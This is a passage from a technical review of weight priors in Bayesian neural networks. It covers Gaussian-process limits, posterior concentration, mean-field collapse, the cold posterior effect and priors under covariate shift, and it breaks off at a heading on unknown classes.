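For numerical outputs with Gaussian noise, the exact posterior of a wide network tends to the posterior of the corresponding Gaussian process, which has a closed form. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, give it for noise variance 1; with noise variance $\sigma^2$ it is

$$m(x) = k_{xD}\,(k_{DD}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,y, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - k_{xD}\,(k_{DD}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k_{Dx}$$

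where $k_{DD}$ holds the kernel values among the training inputs, $k_{xD}$ those between the new input and the training inputs, and $y$ the observed targets. The targets appear in the mean but not in the variance. With the kernel and the noise fixed, the posterior variance depends only on where the inputs lie.

For example, suppose there is one observation, the function has prior variance 1 everywhere, the noise variance is 0.1, and the function values at the new and observed inputs have a prior correlation of 0.9. If the observed target is 0.5, the prediction is 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.51. If the target is 10, more than nine standard deviations from its prior mean, the prediction is 8.2 and the standard deviation is still 0.51. Conflict between the prior and the data therefore does not increase the uncertainty in very wide networks with priors on all their weights, just as it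 did not in the alloy estimate.

A practitioner can soften this by tuning the kernel or the noise level to the data, which gives the targets an indirect influence. Finite-width networks adapt to the data to some extent without such tuning. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) analyses networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of observations and finds that a rescaled, data-dependent kernel replaces the fixed one. The fixed kernel returns as the ratio of data to width goes to zero. Papagiannouli and colleagues also find that the posterior favours a kernel under which the observed targets are more probable, but they strengthen the likelihood in proportion to the width, so their result does not describe the ordinary posterior.

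### When data override the prior, and why networks are different

With enough measurements, the data eventually overrode a wrong Gaussian prior for the alloy's strength. The general version of this is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Let $\hat w_n$ be the maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ observations, and let $I(w_0)$ be the Fisher information, which measures how sharply one observation distinguishes the true parameters $w_0$ from nearby values. In the form given by *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026), the theorem states that

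$$\Big\|\,p(w\mid D_n) - \mathcal{N}\big(\hat w_n,\ \tfrac{1}{n} I(w_0)^{-1}\big)\Big\|_{\mathrm{TV}} \to 0$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The prior does not appear in the limit. Bayesian intervals then agree with ordinary confidence intervals and have the right coverage, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains, provided that the model is correct and some regularity conditions hold.

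One of these conditions is that the data can identify every parameter. A network with 100 inputs, 170 hidden units and 17,170 weights fails this condition when trained on 70 observations. At any setting of the weights, there are at least 17,100 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves all 70 fitted outputs the same, so the Fisher information has no inverse and the formula above is meaningless. The likelihood is flat in those directions, so the prior determines the shape of the posterior there.

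Having somewhat more data than weights may not be enough either. The proofs in *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025), which studies data arriving in batches, assume that the number of observations in each batch far exceeds the square or the cube of the number of parameters. For a small network with 10,000 weights, the square alone is 100 million. These conditions are sufficient, and the theorem might hold with less data, but they show how far a typical network is from the setting where statisticians can safely ignore the prior.

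Much of the influence that remains on the weights is harmless. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, start with a network that can only represent a straight line through the origin:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{1,j}\,w_{2,j}\,x$$

Enough data determine the slope, which is the sum of the products, to any desired precision. Yet as $H$ grows, each weight's posterior approaches its prior, because many combinations of weights give the same slope. Kobialka and colleagues call this prior conformity and report it in ReLU networks too. A weight's posterior is therefore a poor guide to whether the network has learned anything, and the relevant test is whether the prior still affects the function.

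### Evidence that the function can be learned

Theoretical results on posterior concentration are encouraging. Concentration means that, as data accumulate, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on functions ever closer to the true one. *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024) proves that fully connected networks concentrate at the optimal rate under a broad class of weight priors, including the plain Gaussian. *Operator-Split Bayesian Learning for Elliptic PDEs with Unequal Interior and Boundary Data* (2026), which applies the theorem to physical equations, specifies that the rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem requires the prior to give enough probability to bounded regions of weight space, a quantitative condition similar to Cromwell's rule. For sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, *Posterior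 Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) shows that the user does not need to know how smooth the true function is.

These theorems apply to a fixed problem as the amount of data grows and the architecture grows with it at a suitable rate. They do not give the number of observations a particular network needs. A concentration rate describes the size of the errors, but a posterior can shrink at the best possible rate and still have 95% intervals with the wrong coverage.

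Coverage can depend on the prior even with unlimited data. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) studies linear regression with many coefficients and a weak signal. When the prior matches the true distribution of the coefficients, 95% intervals have 95% coverage on average. Otherwise, coverage still depends on the prior in the limit, and the paper gives a formula for it.

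### Fisher and Marzouk's exact calculations

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, examined whether predictions become more certain when the network grows along with the data. They studied networks with one hidden layer and found a way to avoid approximate inference. The output weights have the usual Gaussian prior, but the inner weights can take only $J$ fixed settings $\Theta_1,\dots,\Theta_J$. For any one setting, the hidden units are fixed features and the problem is linear regression, with an exact Gaussian answer. The full predictive distribution is a mixture of these:

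$$p(y^*\mid x^*, D) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}\big(y^*;\,\mu_j, v_j\big), \qquad \pi_j \propto \rho_j\,p(D\mid\Theta_j)$$

where $\rho_j$ is the prior probability of a setting and $p(D\mid\Theta_j)$ is its evidence.

In a first set of experiments, Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 weight settings from a Gaussian, as a discrete stand-in for the standard prior. The networks had 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs, and the numbers of hidden units and observations ranged from half to twice the number of inputs. The data reduced the variance of every predictive distribution they plotted to below that of the prior. But many of these distributions had several peaks, because settings that explained the data about equally well gave different predictions for the new input. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the settings kept a posterior probability above one in a million. An approximation built around a single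 good setting, such as the Laplace approximation, would miss most of the peaks and be too confident.

With more inputs, and about as many observations as hidden units, a single setting often received nearly all the weight, and the variance tended to fall as the training set grew. Fisher and Marzouk warn that this may be an artefact. Even 200,000 random draws cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, so one setting can dominate because the draws missed others that fit comparably well. The variance also changed with the number of settings they drew.

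They therefore built 1,000 settings of the inner weights with identical evidence, using rotations and other transformations of the hidden-unit outputs that would best explain the observed targets. By Bayes' rule, the data cannot change the relative probabilities of settings with identical evidence, so the prior alone determines them. These settings still gave different predictions for new inputs. As the numbers of observations, hidden units and inputs increased in fixed proportion, with 70 observations for every 100 inputs, the predictive variance rose for a given ratio of hidden units to observations.

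Fisher and Marzouk conclude that data may be unable to override the prior in overparameterised networks. The experiment supports the narrower claim that equally good solutions with different predictions exist at every size tested. How much probability an ordinary Gaussian prior gives these solutions is still unknown. The experiment constructs its prior using the observed targets, so nobody could have stated that prior in advance. Individually, the constructed weights look much like draws from the standard Gaussian, with a slightly wider spread, but this comparison ignores how the weights vary together.

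Fisher and Marzouk's result is consistent with the concentration theorems, in which the true function stays the same as data accumulate. In their experiment the number of inputs also grows, so the problem gets harder as fast as the data arrive. A laboratory that collects more samples of the same five measurements is in the theorems' setting, while one that adds a new sensor for every few new samples is closer to the experiment's.

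### Mean-field networks that ignore the data

The results so far use an exact or nearly exact posterior. Mean-field variational inference instead approximates the posterior by treating all the weights as independent. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that as the network gets wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior, whatever the data. The exact posterior of the same network converges to the Gaussian process posterior, which does depend on the data.

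The theorem holds for any fixed dataset and any depth under three main conditions. The weights have standard Gaussian priors with the scaling that leads to a Gaussian process, and the likelihood is Gaussian with constant noise. The activation is odd ($\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$) and does not change too steeply, which is true of tanh and, after a small adjustment, the sigmoid.

Variational inference chooses the distribution $q$ that maximises the fit to the data minus the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ from the prior $p$. Choosing $q = p$ gives a divergence of zero, so the divergence of the best $q$ is at most its improvement in fit over the prior. This limit depends on the data and not on the network's width. The divergence includes half the squared length of the vector of mean weights, so with one hidden layer that length is bounded however many units there are.

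For the predicted mean to move away from zero, the output weights need non-zero means. The inner weights need them as well, because the average of an odd activation over a symmetric distribution is zero. Both sets of means have bounded length, and the network divides their combined effect by $\sqrt H$. Coker and colleagues obtain

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\big| \le \frac{2}{\sqrt H}\Big(1+\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

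where $d$ is the number of inputs. The right-hand side goes to zero as the width grows. The exact posterior can avoid this trap by making the output weight of each unit slightly correlated with its inner weights. A correlation of order $1/\sqrt H$ in every unit is enough to shift the prediction by a fixed amount at a bounded total divergence, but mean-field inference does not allow any correlation at all.

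In a test with two observations, at $-1$ and $+1$, networks with more than 1,000 hidden units had a predicted mean within about 0.01 of zero. On two real datasets about concrete, wider tanh networks had higher test error. The proven bounds are much looser and guarantee the collapse only when the width far exceeds the number of observations raised to the power $L+1$. For one hidden layer and 1,000 observations, that is far more than a million units.

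ReLU is not odd, so the proof does not cover it, and Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that a ReLU network about four million units wide could still fit. On other datasets, wider ReLU networks were sometimes closer to the prior than narrow ones and sometimes further from it. Their fit generally worsened with width, however, so using ReLU does not reliably prevent the problem.

In this failure, the intervals are as wide as they were before training and may well contain the truth, but the predictions are useless. This differs from the overconfidence that people usually expect from mean-field inference. If someone puts domain knowledge into such a network and gets sensible, cautious predictions, those predictions could reflect the prior alone.

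### Giving the data more weight

An obvious fix is tempering, which gives the data more weight by raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below 1. Cold posteriors also raise the prior to this power. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, calculated how fast $T$ would have to fall as the network widens. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, which have no activation function and so can represent only linear functions, but for which exact calculation is possible.

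Without tempering, the collapse in these networks happens at a finite width, beyond which the mean of every weight is exactly zero. With tempering, the predictive mean and variance respond at different rates:

| How $T$ falls as the width $H$ grows | Predictive mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| More slowly than $1/\sqrt H$ | Prior | Prior |
| As $1/\sqrt H$ | Between prior and least squares | Prior |
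| Between $1/\sqrt H$ and $1/H$ | Least squares | Prior |
| As $1/H$ | Least squares | Between zero and prior |
| Faster than $1/H$ | Least squares | Zero |

The exact posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the least-squares prediction, which uses the data alone. The exact posterior variance is smaller than the prior variance. With suitable constants, a temperature of order $1/\sqrt H$ recovers the exact mean and one of order $1/H$ recovers the exact variance, but no schedule of this form recovers both.

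In the simulation, the exact wide-network posterior had a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25 at the test point. A temperature schedule tuned for the mean left the variance at the prior's value of 0.50. The schedule tuned for the variance gave a mean of 2.05, twice the correct value, as if there had been no prior. Earlier proposals recommended temperatures of order $1/H$, which in this setting remove the prior's influence on the prediction and at best match the uncertainty of a model that still has a prior. Nobody has shown that nonlinear networks also need different schedules for the mean and the variance.

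Zhang and Randrianarisoa also report 2026 work by Odgers and colleagues, which found that mean-field inference in linear regression overestimates the predictive variance for inputs like the training data and underestimates it in other directions. This qualifies the common view that mean-field inference underestimates uncertainty.

### The architecture as a prior

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argued that results like these are the wrong way to judge standard weight priors, because "the prior over parameters, in isolation, has no meaning" and only its combination with an architecture gives a distribution over functions. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so it treats a pattern in one corner much like the same pattern in another. This builds in substantial knowledge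 about images, however vague the prior on the filter weights is. Wilson's *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) gives this as a reason why ordinary training works too.

Some of the evidence comes from untrained networks. In 2018, Ulyanov and colleagues found that randomly initialised convolutional networks were very good at removing noise from photographs and filling in missing parts. In another experiment that Wilson and Izmailov cite, a simple classifier reached 54% accuracy on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy rose to 71% when the images were first passed through an untrained convolutional network, and adding weight decay raised it by only another 2 points.

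Wilson and Izmailov also sampled the weights of convolutional networks from Gaussian priors and applied the networks to images of handwritten digits. At every prior variance they tried, outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits. Part of this correlation may not depend on the convolutional architecture, since two images of the same digit share many pixels.

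*Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) compared architectures more directly by testing how well networks drawn from the prior split images of two classes, such as cars and birds, ignoring which class got which label. Convolutional networks generally did better than fully connected ones, and convolutional networks whose filters had a prior favouring edge-like patterns did better still. Accuracy tended to fall with depth, as one would expect if deep priors make all inputs look alike. Architecture therefore supplies useful knowledge, and a more careful weight prior can add to it.

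The sharpest dispute was over a prior with variance 10 for every weight. Wenzel and colleagues had shown that a network drawn from this prior assigns almost all CIFAR-10 images to one class, and took this as a sign of a bad prior. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the result but attributed it to the scale of the logits, as in the example of the patients. Averaged over many draws, the predictions were spread evenly across the classes. When the networks were trained on 10, 100 and then 1,000 images, they quickly stopped favouring one class. With a smaller prior variance, they did not favour one class even before training.

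They distinguished this scale from the prior covariance between outputs, which measures how similar two inputs are under the network's prior. Data correct the scale quickly, but the covariance still matters with very large datasets. This fits the Gaussian process formulas, in which the kernel determines how much each observation affects predictions at other inputs. In a region without observations, predictions still follow the prior set by the kernel.

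The argument is strongest for images, where architectures build in decades of knowledge about what makes two pictures alike. A fully connected network that takes five laboratory measurements as input has no comparable knowledge of chemistry built in. The argument also concerns accuracy more than uncertainty. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), which deals with recognising inputs unlike the training data, compared two weight priors for the same network. The network fitted the data well with either prior, but its predictive uncertainties differed greatly between the two.

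## Benchmark experiments with general-purpose weight priors

Researchers rely largely on experiments to learn how much an ordinary weight prior matters in a network of practical size. They train the same network on the same data under several priors, none of which contains knowledge about the task, and compare accuracy, NLL and ECE. Much of this work responds to a 2020 finding that Bayesian networks predicted better when researchers deliberately made the posteriors too narrow. That finding cast doubt on the standard Gaussian prior.

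### The cold posterior effect

A temperature $T$ changes the width of the posterior:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[\,p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,\big]^{1/T}$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. With $T = 0.1$, every training example counts ten times and a Gaussian prior has a tenth of its original variance. As $T$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates at the posterior's peak, which is the solution that training with weight decay searches for.

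In the alloy example, cooling would only do harm, because it leaves the posterior mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by $T$. At $T = 0.1$, coverage under the correctly centred prior would fall from 99% to 62%. A classifier's predicted probabilities are averages over the outputs of many networks, so narrowing the posterior also changes the predictions and may improve them.

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on 50,000 examples to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They also trained a smaller text network on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. Every weight had a standard Gaussian prior. For the photographs, they ran a stochastic-gradient sampler for 1,500 passes through the training data and averaged the predictions of 27 networks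 from that run.

For the photographs, accuracy and NLL were clearly better at temperatures below 0.1 than at 1, and they stayed better down to 0.0001. At $T = 1$, the Bayesian average did worse than a single network with ordinary training, which reached 92.2% accuracy. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. On both tasks, the ordinary posterior also had worse ECE than the cooled posteriors.

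This is the cold posterior effect. If the prior and likelihood are right and the inference is exact, no other temperature should beat $T = 1$ on average, so at least one of these three conditions must fail. Wenzel and colleagues checked the inference first. They generated artificial data from the prior of small networks, for which $T = 1$ has to be best on average, and both their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did best at that temperature. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect. Longer sampling would not have helped much either, since they estimated that infinitely many networks at $T = 1$ would reach an NLL of 0.341 on the photographs, still worse than the cold posteriors.

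Wenzel and colleagues then examined the prior. Individual networks drawn from it put nearly all photographs into the same few classes. In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as the networks got deeper or wider, which is consistent with a bad prior doing more damage in larger models. Other results fitted this explanation less well, since the effect persisted at every prior variance they tried. When they used less training data, which gives the prior more influence, the Bayesian average got worse relative to ordinary training on the reviews but better on the photographs. They concluded that the prior was implicated but might not be the only cause.

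Many earlier papers had used cold posteriors without drawing attention to it. In variational inference, this is usually done by multiplying the divergence from the prior by a factor below 1, which is equivalent to cooling only the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues found published factors from 1/2 down to 1/100,000. In one paper that used sampling, the temperature was the result of a programming mistake.

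### Data augmentation

Image networks usually train on random variations of each photograph, such as mirrored or slightly shifted copies. This practice, called data augmentation, adds the information that these changes don't alter what the photograph shows. The likelihood still counts each photograph only once, so a lower temperature could be compensating for the undercounted data.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tested this by rerunning the photograph experiment with Wenzel and colleagues' code, with and without augmentation. They also tried both batch normalisation and filter response normalisation. Both methods rescale the signals inside the network, but only batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, which makes the likelihood unclear.

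| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | NLL, $T=1$ | NLL, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The cold posterior effect reverses without data augmentation, and Izmailov and colleagues call it largely an artefact of augmentation. In the table, augmentation raises accuracy by 6 to 9 points at $T = 0.1$ but by about 1 point at $T = 1$, so switching it off removes the effect mainly by making the cold posterior worse. The best classifier in the table still uses a cold posterior.

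In their main experiment, Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors to get as close as possible to the exact posterior. Sampling 720 networks for CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. With no augmentation and $T = 1$, averaging the sampled networks' predictions gave 89.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 networks and 83.4% for a single network. The Bayesian network therefore beat strong competitors even with a plain Gaussian prior, given accurate inference and a clean likelihood.

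The result on film reviews is harder to explain because that experiment used no augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with its default settings and obtained 85.5% accuracy at $T = 1$, whereas the original paper had reported about 81%. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and NLL of the temperatures they tried between 0.03 and 10, although colder posteriors had a slightly better ECE. The original result for text may therefore be partly due to the sampler's settings.

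Undercounting is unlikely to be the whole explanation for images either. Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect can persist when the likelihood properly accounts for data augmentation.

### Curated labels and small training sets

Aitchison proposed in 2020 that the cold posterior effect comes from how people build datasets. Suppose a picture enters a dataset only if $S$ labellers independently agree on its class. If each says "cat" with probability $p$, all of them say it with probability $p^S$. The correct likelihood is then the usual one raised to the power $S$, which is the same as cooling it to $T = 1/S$. For a picture that looks equally like a cat and a dog, two labellers both say "cat" 25% of the time and both say "dog" 25% of the time. The other 50% of the time they disagree, and the picture never enters the dataset.

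The argument is a special case of a more general one, in which the model assumes more noise than there is. If the engineer assumed a noise variance of 16 instead of 4, cooling the likelihood to $T = 1/4$ would exactly correct the error. Adlam and colleagues showed in 2020 that this kind of error produces cold posteriors in Gaussian process regression, where inference is exact.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested the competing explanations one at a time on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cut from street photographs. Human labellers had curated both datasets, yet without augmentation $T = 1$ was close to optimal on both. They then simulated much stricter curation, using copies of a trained network as the labellers, and the cold posterior effect appeared only when they filtered the test images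 as well as the training images. Augmentation also produced the effect, as it had for Izmailov and colleagues.

Noci and colleagues' third test used random subsets of SVHN, from 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation or extra curation. Cooling helped more on smaller subsets. Under the curation theory, the best temperature should be the same for every size, but a bad prior should do more damage when there is less data to outweigh it. They therefore took this result as a strong indication that the prior was at fault.

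This evidence is indirect, because the experiments varied the amount of data and kept the prior the same. In a toy problem, Noci and colleagues drew 32 points from two overlapping clusters, for which the best possible boundary is a straight line. The average boundary was more complicated at $T = 1$ than at $T = 0.01$, which suggests that the Gaussian prior might give too much probability to complicated functions. They did not check whether the same happens with real images.

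Each factor could produce the effect on its own, so they expected no single fix. Their results are also a reason not to treat cold posteriors as a general symptom of wrong models. Statisticians had earlier studied models that wrongly assume constant noise and found that temperatures above 1 helped.

### Priors copied from trained networks

If the standard Gaussian were the cause, a better weight prior should remove the effect. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and others looked for better priors by training networks in the ordinary way without weight decay, examining how the weights were distributed, and building the main features into new priors.

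In fully connected networks, the weights were heavy-tailed, meaning that a few were far larger than expected from a Gaussian fitted to the rest. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) notes that such tails develop gradually during training, even if the weights start out Gaussian. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights in the same filter tended to have similar values.

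Heavy-tailed priors improved the predictions of fully connected networks and weakened the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, they could also remove the effect but improved performance less. Spatially correlated priors improved the predictions of convolutional networks but did not reduce the effect. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), priors of this kind seem to weaken the effect in smaller models and strengthen it in larger ones.

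The strength of the effect is therefore a poor measure of a prior's quality. It compares predictions at two temperatures under the same prior, and a new prior can improve both while widening the gap between them. Priors copied from trained weights are also not domain knowledge in the usual sense because, like learned priors, they come from fitting networks to data.

### Changing the width and family of the prior

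Izmailov and colleagues also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to compare priors. Very narrow Gaussian priors hurt performance, but a wide range of larger variances gave similar results, all better than ordinary training. One explanation they offer is that beyond a certain width, nearly every network in the average is already almost certain of its answers, so widening the prior further changes little. The average can still be well calibrated because the networks can disagree. If seven out of ten are sure that a picture shows a cat and three are sure that it shows a dog, the average gives a 70% probability of a cat.

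On the film reviews they compared a Gaussian prior with a mixture of two Gaussians and with a logistic distribution, which has slightly heavier tails:

| Prior | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.029 | 0.311 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.025 | 0.317 |
| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.024 | 0.304 |

These differences are small. With 25,000 test reviews, as in Wenzel and colleagues' experiment, chance alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.2 points, and each row comes from a single run. Yet the prior still strongly influenced the weights, since most had a posterior standard deviation close to the prior one. This matches the prior conformity found by Kobialka and colleagues, in which the data determine the function but not the individual weights.

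Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes more compute than most practitioners have. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) asked whether the prior family matters with methods that need less compute. They compared Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors, whose tails differ greatly. The probability that a weight lies more than five scale units from zero is below one in a million under a Gaussian prior and about 13% under a Cauchy prior.

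They combined these priors with seven inference methods: two versions of mean-field variational inference, a Laplace approximation and four particle methods. Two of the particle methods push the networks' weights apart, and the other two push their predictions apart. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each combination, they varied the temperature from 1 to one ten-millionth, without data augmentation, and averaged three runs. They measured accuracy, NLL, ECE and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

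For a given method and dataset, the curves for the different priors largely overlapped on all four measures. The priors differed most clearly for one particle method on FashionMNIST, but this difference was still much smaller than the differences between methods. In earlier work, Fortuin and colleagues' heavy-tailed priors had similarly made little difference in a supplementary test with mean-field inference, although they had helped with a stochastic-gradient sampler.

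The choice of inference method mattered far more than the choice of prior. The mean-field methods gave the weakest results on all three datasets, even at their best temperatures, although lowering the temperature helped them a lot. The Laplace approximation had a good NLL but a poor ECE, and its response to temperature varied. Particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training. Methods that push weights apart were almost insensitive to temperature, and methods that push predictions apart were slightly more sensitive. Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and only then working on the prior family.

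They are careful not to conclude that priors are unimportant. They fixed the scale of each prior in advance and tested only simple families that treat all weights alike, leaving out priors on functions and priors learned from data. They ran the Laplace approximation only with the priors its software supports. Their tuning budget was small, and they chose settings by validation accuracy, which may have favoured accuracy over good uncertainty estimates. They attribute isolated spikes in the Laplace approximation's NLL and ECE to this tuning procedure.

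There are two further reasons for caution. At very low temperatures the posterior shrinks to its peak, where the prior acts only as a kind of weight decay, so the choice of prior family can make little difference over much of the temperature range. The test images also came from the same sources as the training images, so the study did not test unfamiliar inputs, where a prior matters most for uncertainty.

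### Why cooling helps mean-field networks

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the strong effect in mean-field networks comes from an error in the approximation, which Odgers and colleagues analysed in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference Can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026). A model with two weights shows how this can happen.

Let the prediction be $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with a standard Gaussian prior on both weights. In every training example the two inputs are equal to 1, so the data reveal only the sum of the weights. Suppose there are 100 observations with noise variance 1. The inverse of the exact posterior covariance is

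$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 100 \\ 100 & 101 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best approximation with independent Gaussians gives each weight a variance of 1/101, the reciprocal of the corresponding diagonal entry. The predicted function then has the following variance.

| New input | Exact posterior | Mean-field, $T=1$ | Mean-field, $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$, like the training data | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
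| $(1, -1)$, unlike the training data | 2 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

In the exact posterior, the two weights have a strong negative correlation, so their errors cancel when both inputs are equal. Mean-field inference omits this correlation and overestimates the variance for familiar inputs by a factor of two. With 100 identical inputs instead of two, the factor would be 99. Cooling to $T = 0.5$ corrects almost all of the error for familiar inputs, but it doubles the error for the unfamiliar input, where mean-field inference already underestimates the variance by a factor of 100.

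Nothing is wrong with the prior in this example, so a benefit from cooling is not evidence against the prior when inference is mean-field. Tuning the temperature on validation data that resemble the training data can also make the model more overconfident on other inputs, and the validation score will not show this.

Another remedy is to let the weights vary together. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) wrote each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and applied mean-field inference to the entries of the thin matrices, so weights that depend on the same entry are correlated. This method recognized unfamiliar inputs substantially better than ordinary mean-field inference did, and it was often better calibrated. It changes the prior as well as the inference, because it excludes every weight matrix that is not such a product.

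### The prior among other settings

Most benchmarks change one setting at a time, which can hide the effect of a prior that matters only in combination with something else. Koermer and Klein (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, varied seven settings at once. They fitted mean-field networks to two artificial regression problems, with one and two inputs respectively. For each problem they tried 750 combinations, with prior standard deviations from about 0.3 to 3 and prior means from $-2$ to 2. They scored the mean prediction by its error, and the prediction intervals by their width plus a penalty for each miss.

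They then calculated the share of the variation in these scores that each setting explained, first by itself and then including its interactions with other settings. Each interaction counts towards every setting involved, so the second set of shares can add up to more than 100%.

| Setting | Share explained alone | Share including interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Prior standard deviation | 1–5% | 36–61% |
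| Prior mean | 0–1% | 25–42% |
| Learning rate (step size in training) | 12–23% | 69–81% |

Changing only the prior's width typically has little effect, although the width has a large influence in combination with other settings. The best width on average was about 1 for the one-input problem and close to the smallest value tried for the other. These figures depend on the ranges that Koermer and Klein chose, and both problems are far simpler than image classification.

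On average, the networks did best when the divergence from the prior had a weight of 0.1, the smallest tested. Koermer and Klein suggest that a small weight lets the posterior move away from a prior that is almost certainly wrong, and they recommend tuning the weight instead of trying to specify a good prior. The same pattern would appear if the small weight were correcting the mean-field error, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

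### Shifted inputs

On clean images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a Gaussian prior had beaten every alternative that Izmailov and colleagues tried. They also tested the same CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images, for example with added noise or blur:

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% |
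| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The method closest to the exact posterior lost the most accuracy and ended up about as accurate as a single ordinary network. In a smaller test on noisy handwritten digits, cooling to $T = 0.001$ closed the gap to ordinary training, but changing the width of the prior did not.

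Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explained the failure later in 2021, in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network receives the sum $\sum_j w_j x_j$ over the pixels of an image. If pixel $j$ is black in every training image, then $x_j = 0$ throughout and the likelihood does not depend on $w_j$. With an independent prior for each weight, the posterior of $w_j$ is exactly its prior, however many images there are. If noise later lights up such pixels, each unit receives an extra random input with variance

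$$\alpha^2 \sum_j x_j^2$$

where $\alpha^2$ is the prior variance and the sum runs over the pixels that used to be black. With $\alpha^2 = 0.2$ and 60 such pixels at half brightness, the variance is 3, which can easily swamp the signal from the rest of the image. Weight decay prevents this in ordinary training. Only the penalty acts on these weights, so it pushes them to zero and the network ignores the pixels.

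The problem can also occur without black pixels. If two neighbouring pixels are equally bright in all training images, the data do not constrain the difference between their weights, and this difference affects the predictions when noise makes the pixels differ. In general, the posterior is the same as the prior in every direction of input space in which the training data do not vary.

Their remedy is a prior based on the training inputs. It gives the weights of each first-layer unit a Gaussian prior with covariance

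$$\alpha\,\hat\Sigma + \epsilon I$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\alpha$ now sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small number. Directions without variation in the training data get a prior variance of only $\epsilon$, so the network nearly ignores them. The prior uses the inputs but not their labels, and it made Bayesian networks more robust to many kinds of shift.

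The data-based prior assumes that anything that did not vary during training is irrelevant. This is sensible for noise in the corner of a photograph, but it may not be for a chemical sensor that read zero throughout training and starts to respond once the network is in use. The standard prior would then make the predictions much more uncertain, which is arguably appropriate, while the data-based prior would largely disregard the reading.

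### Unknown classes

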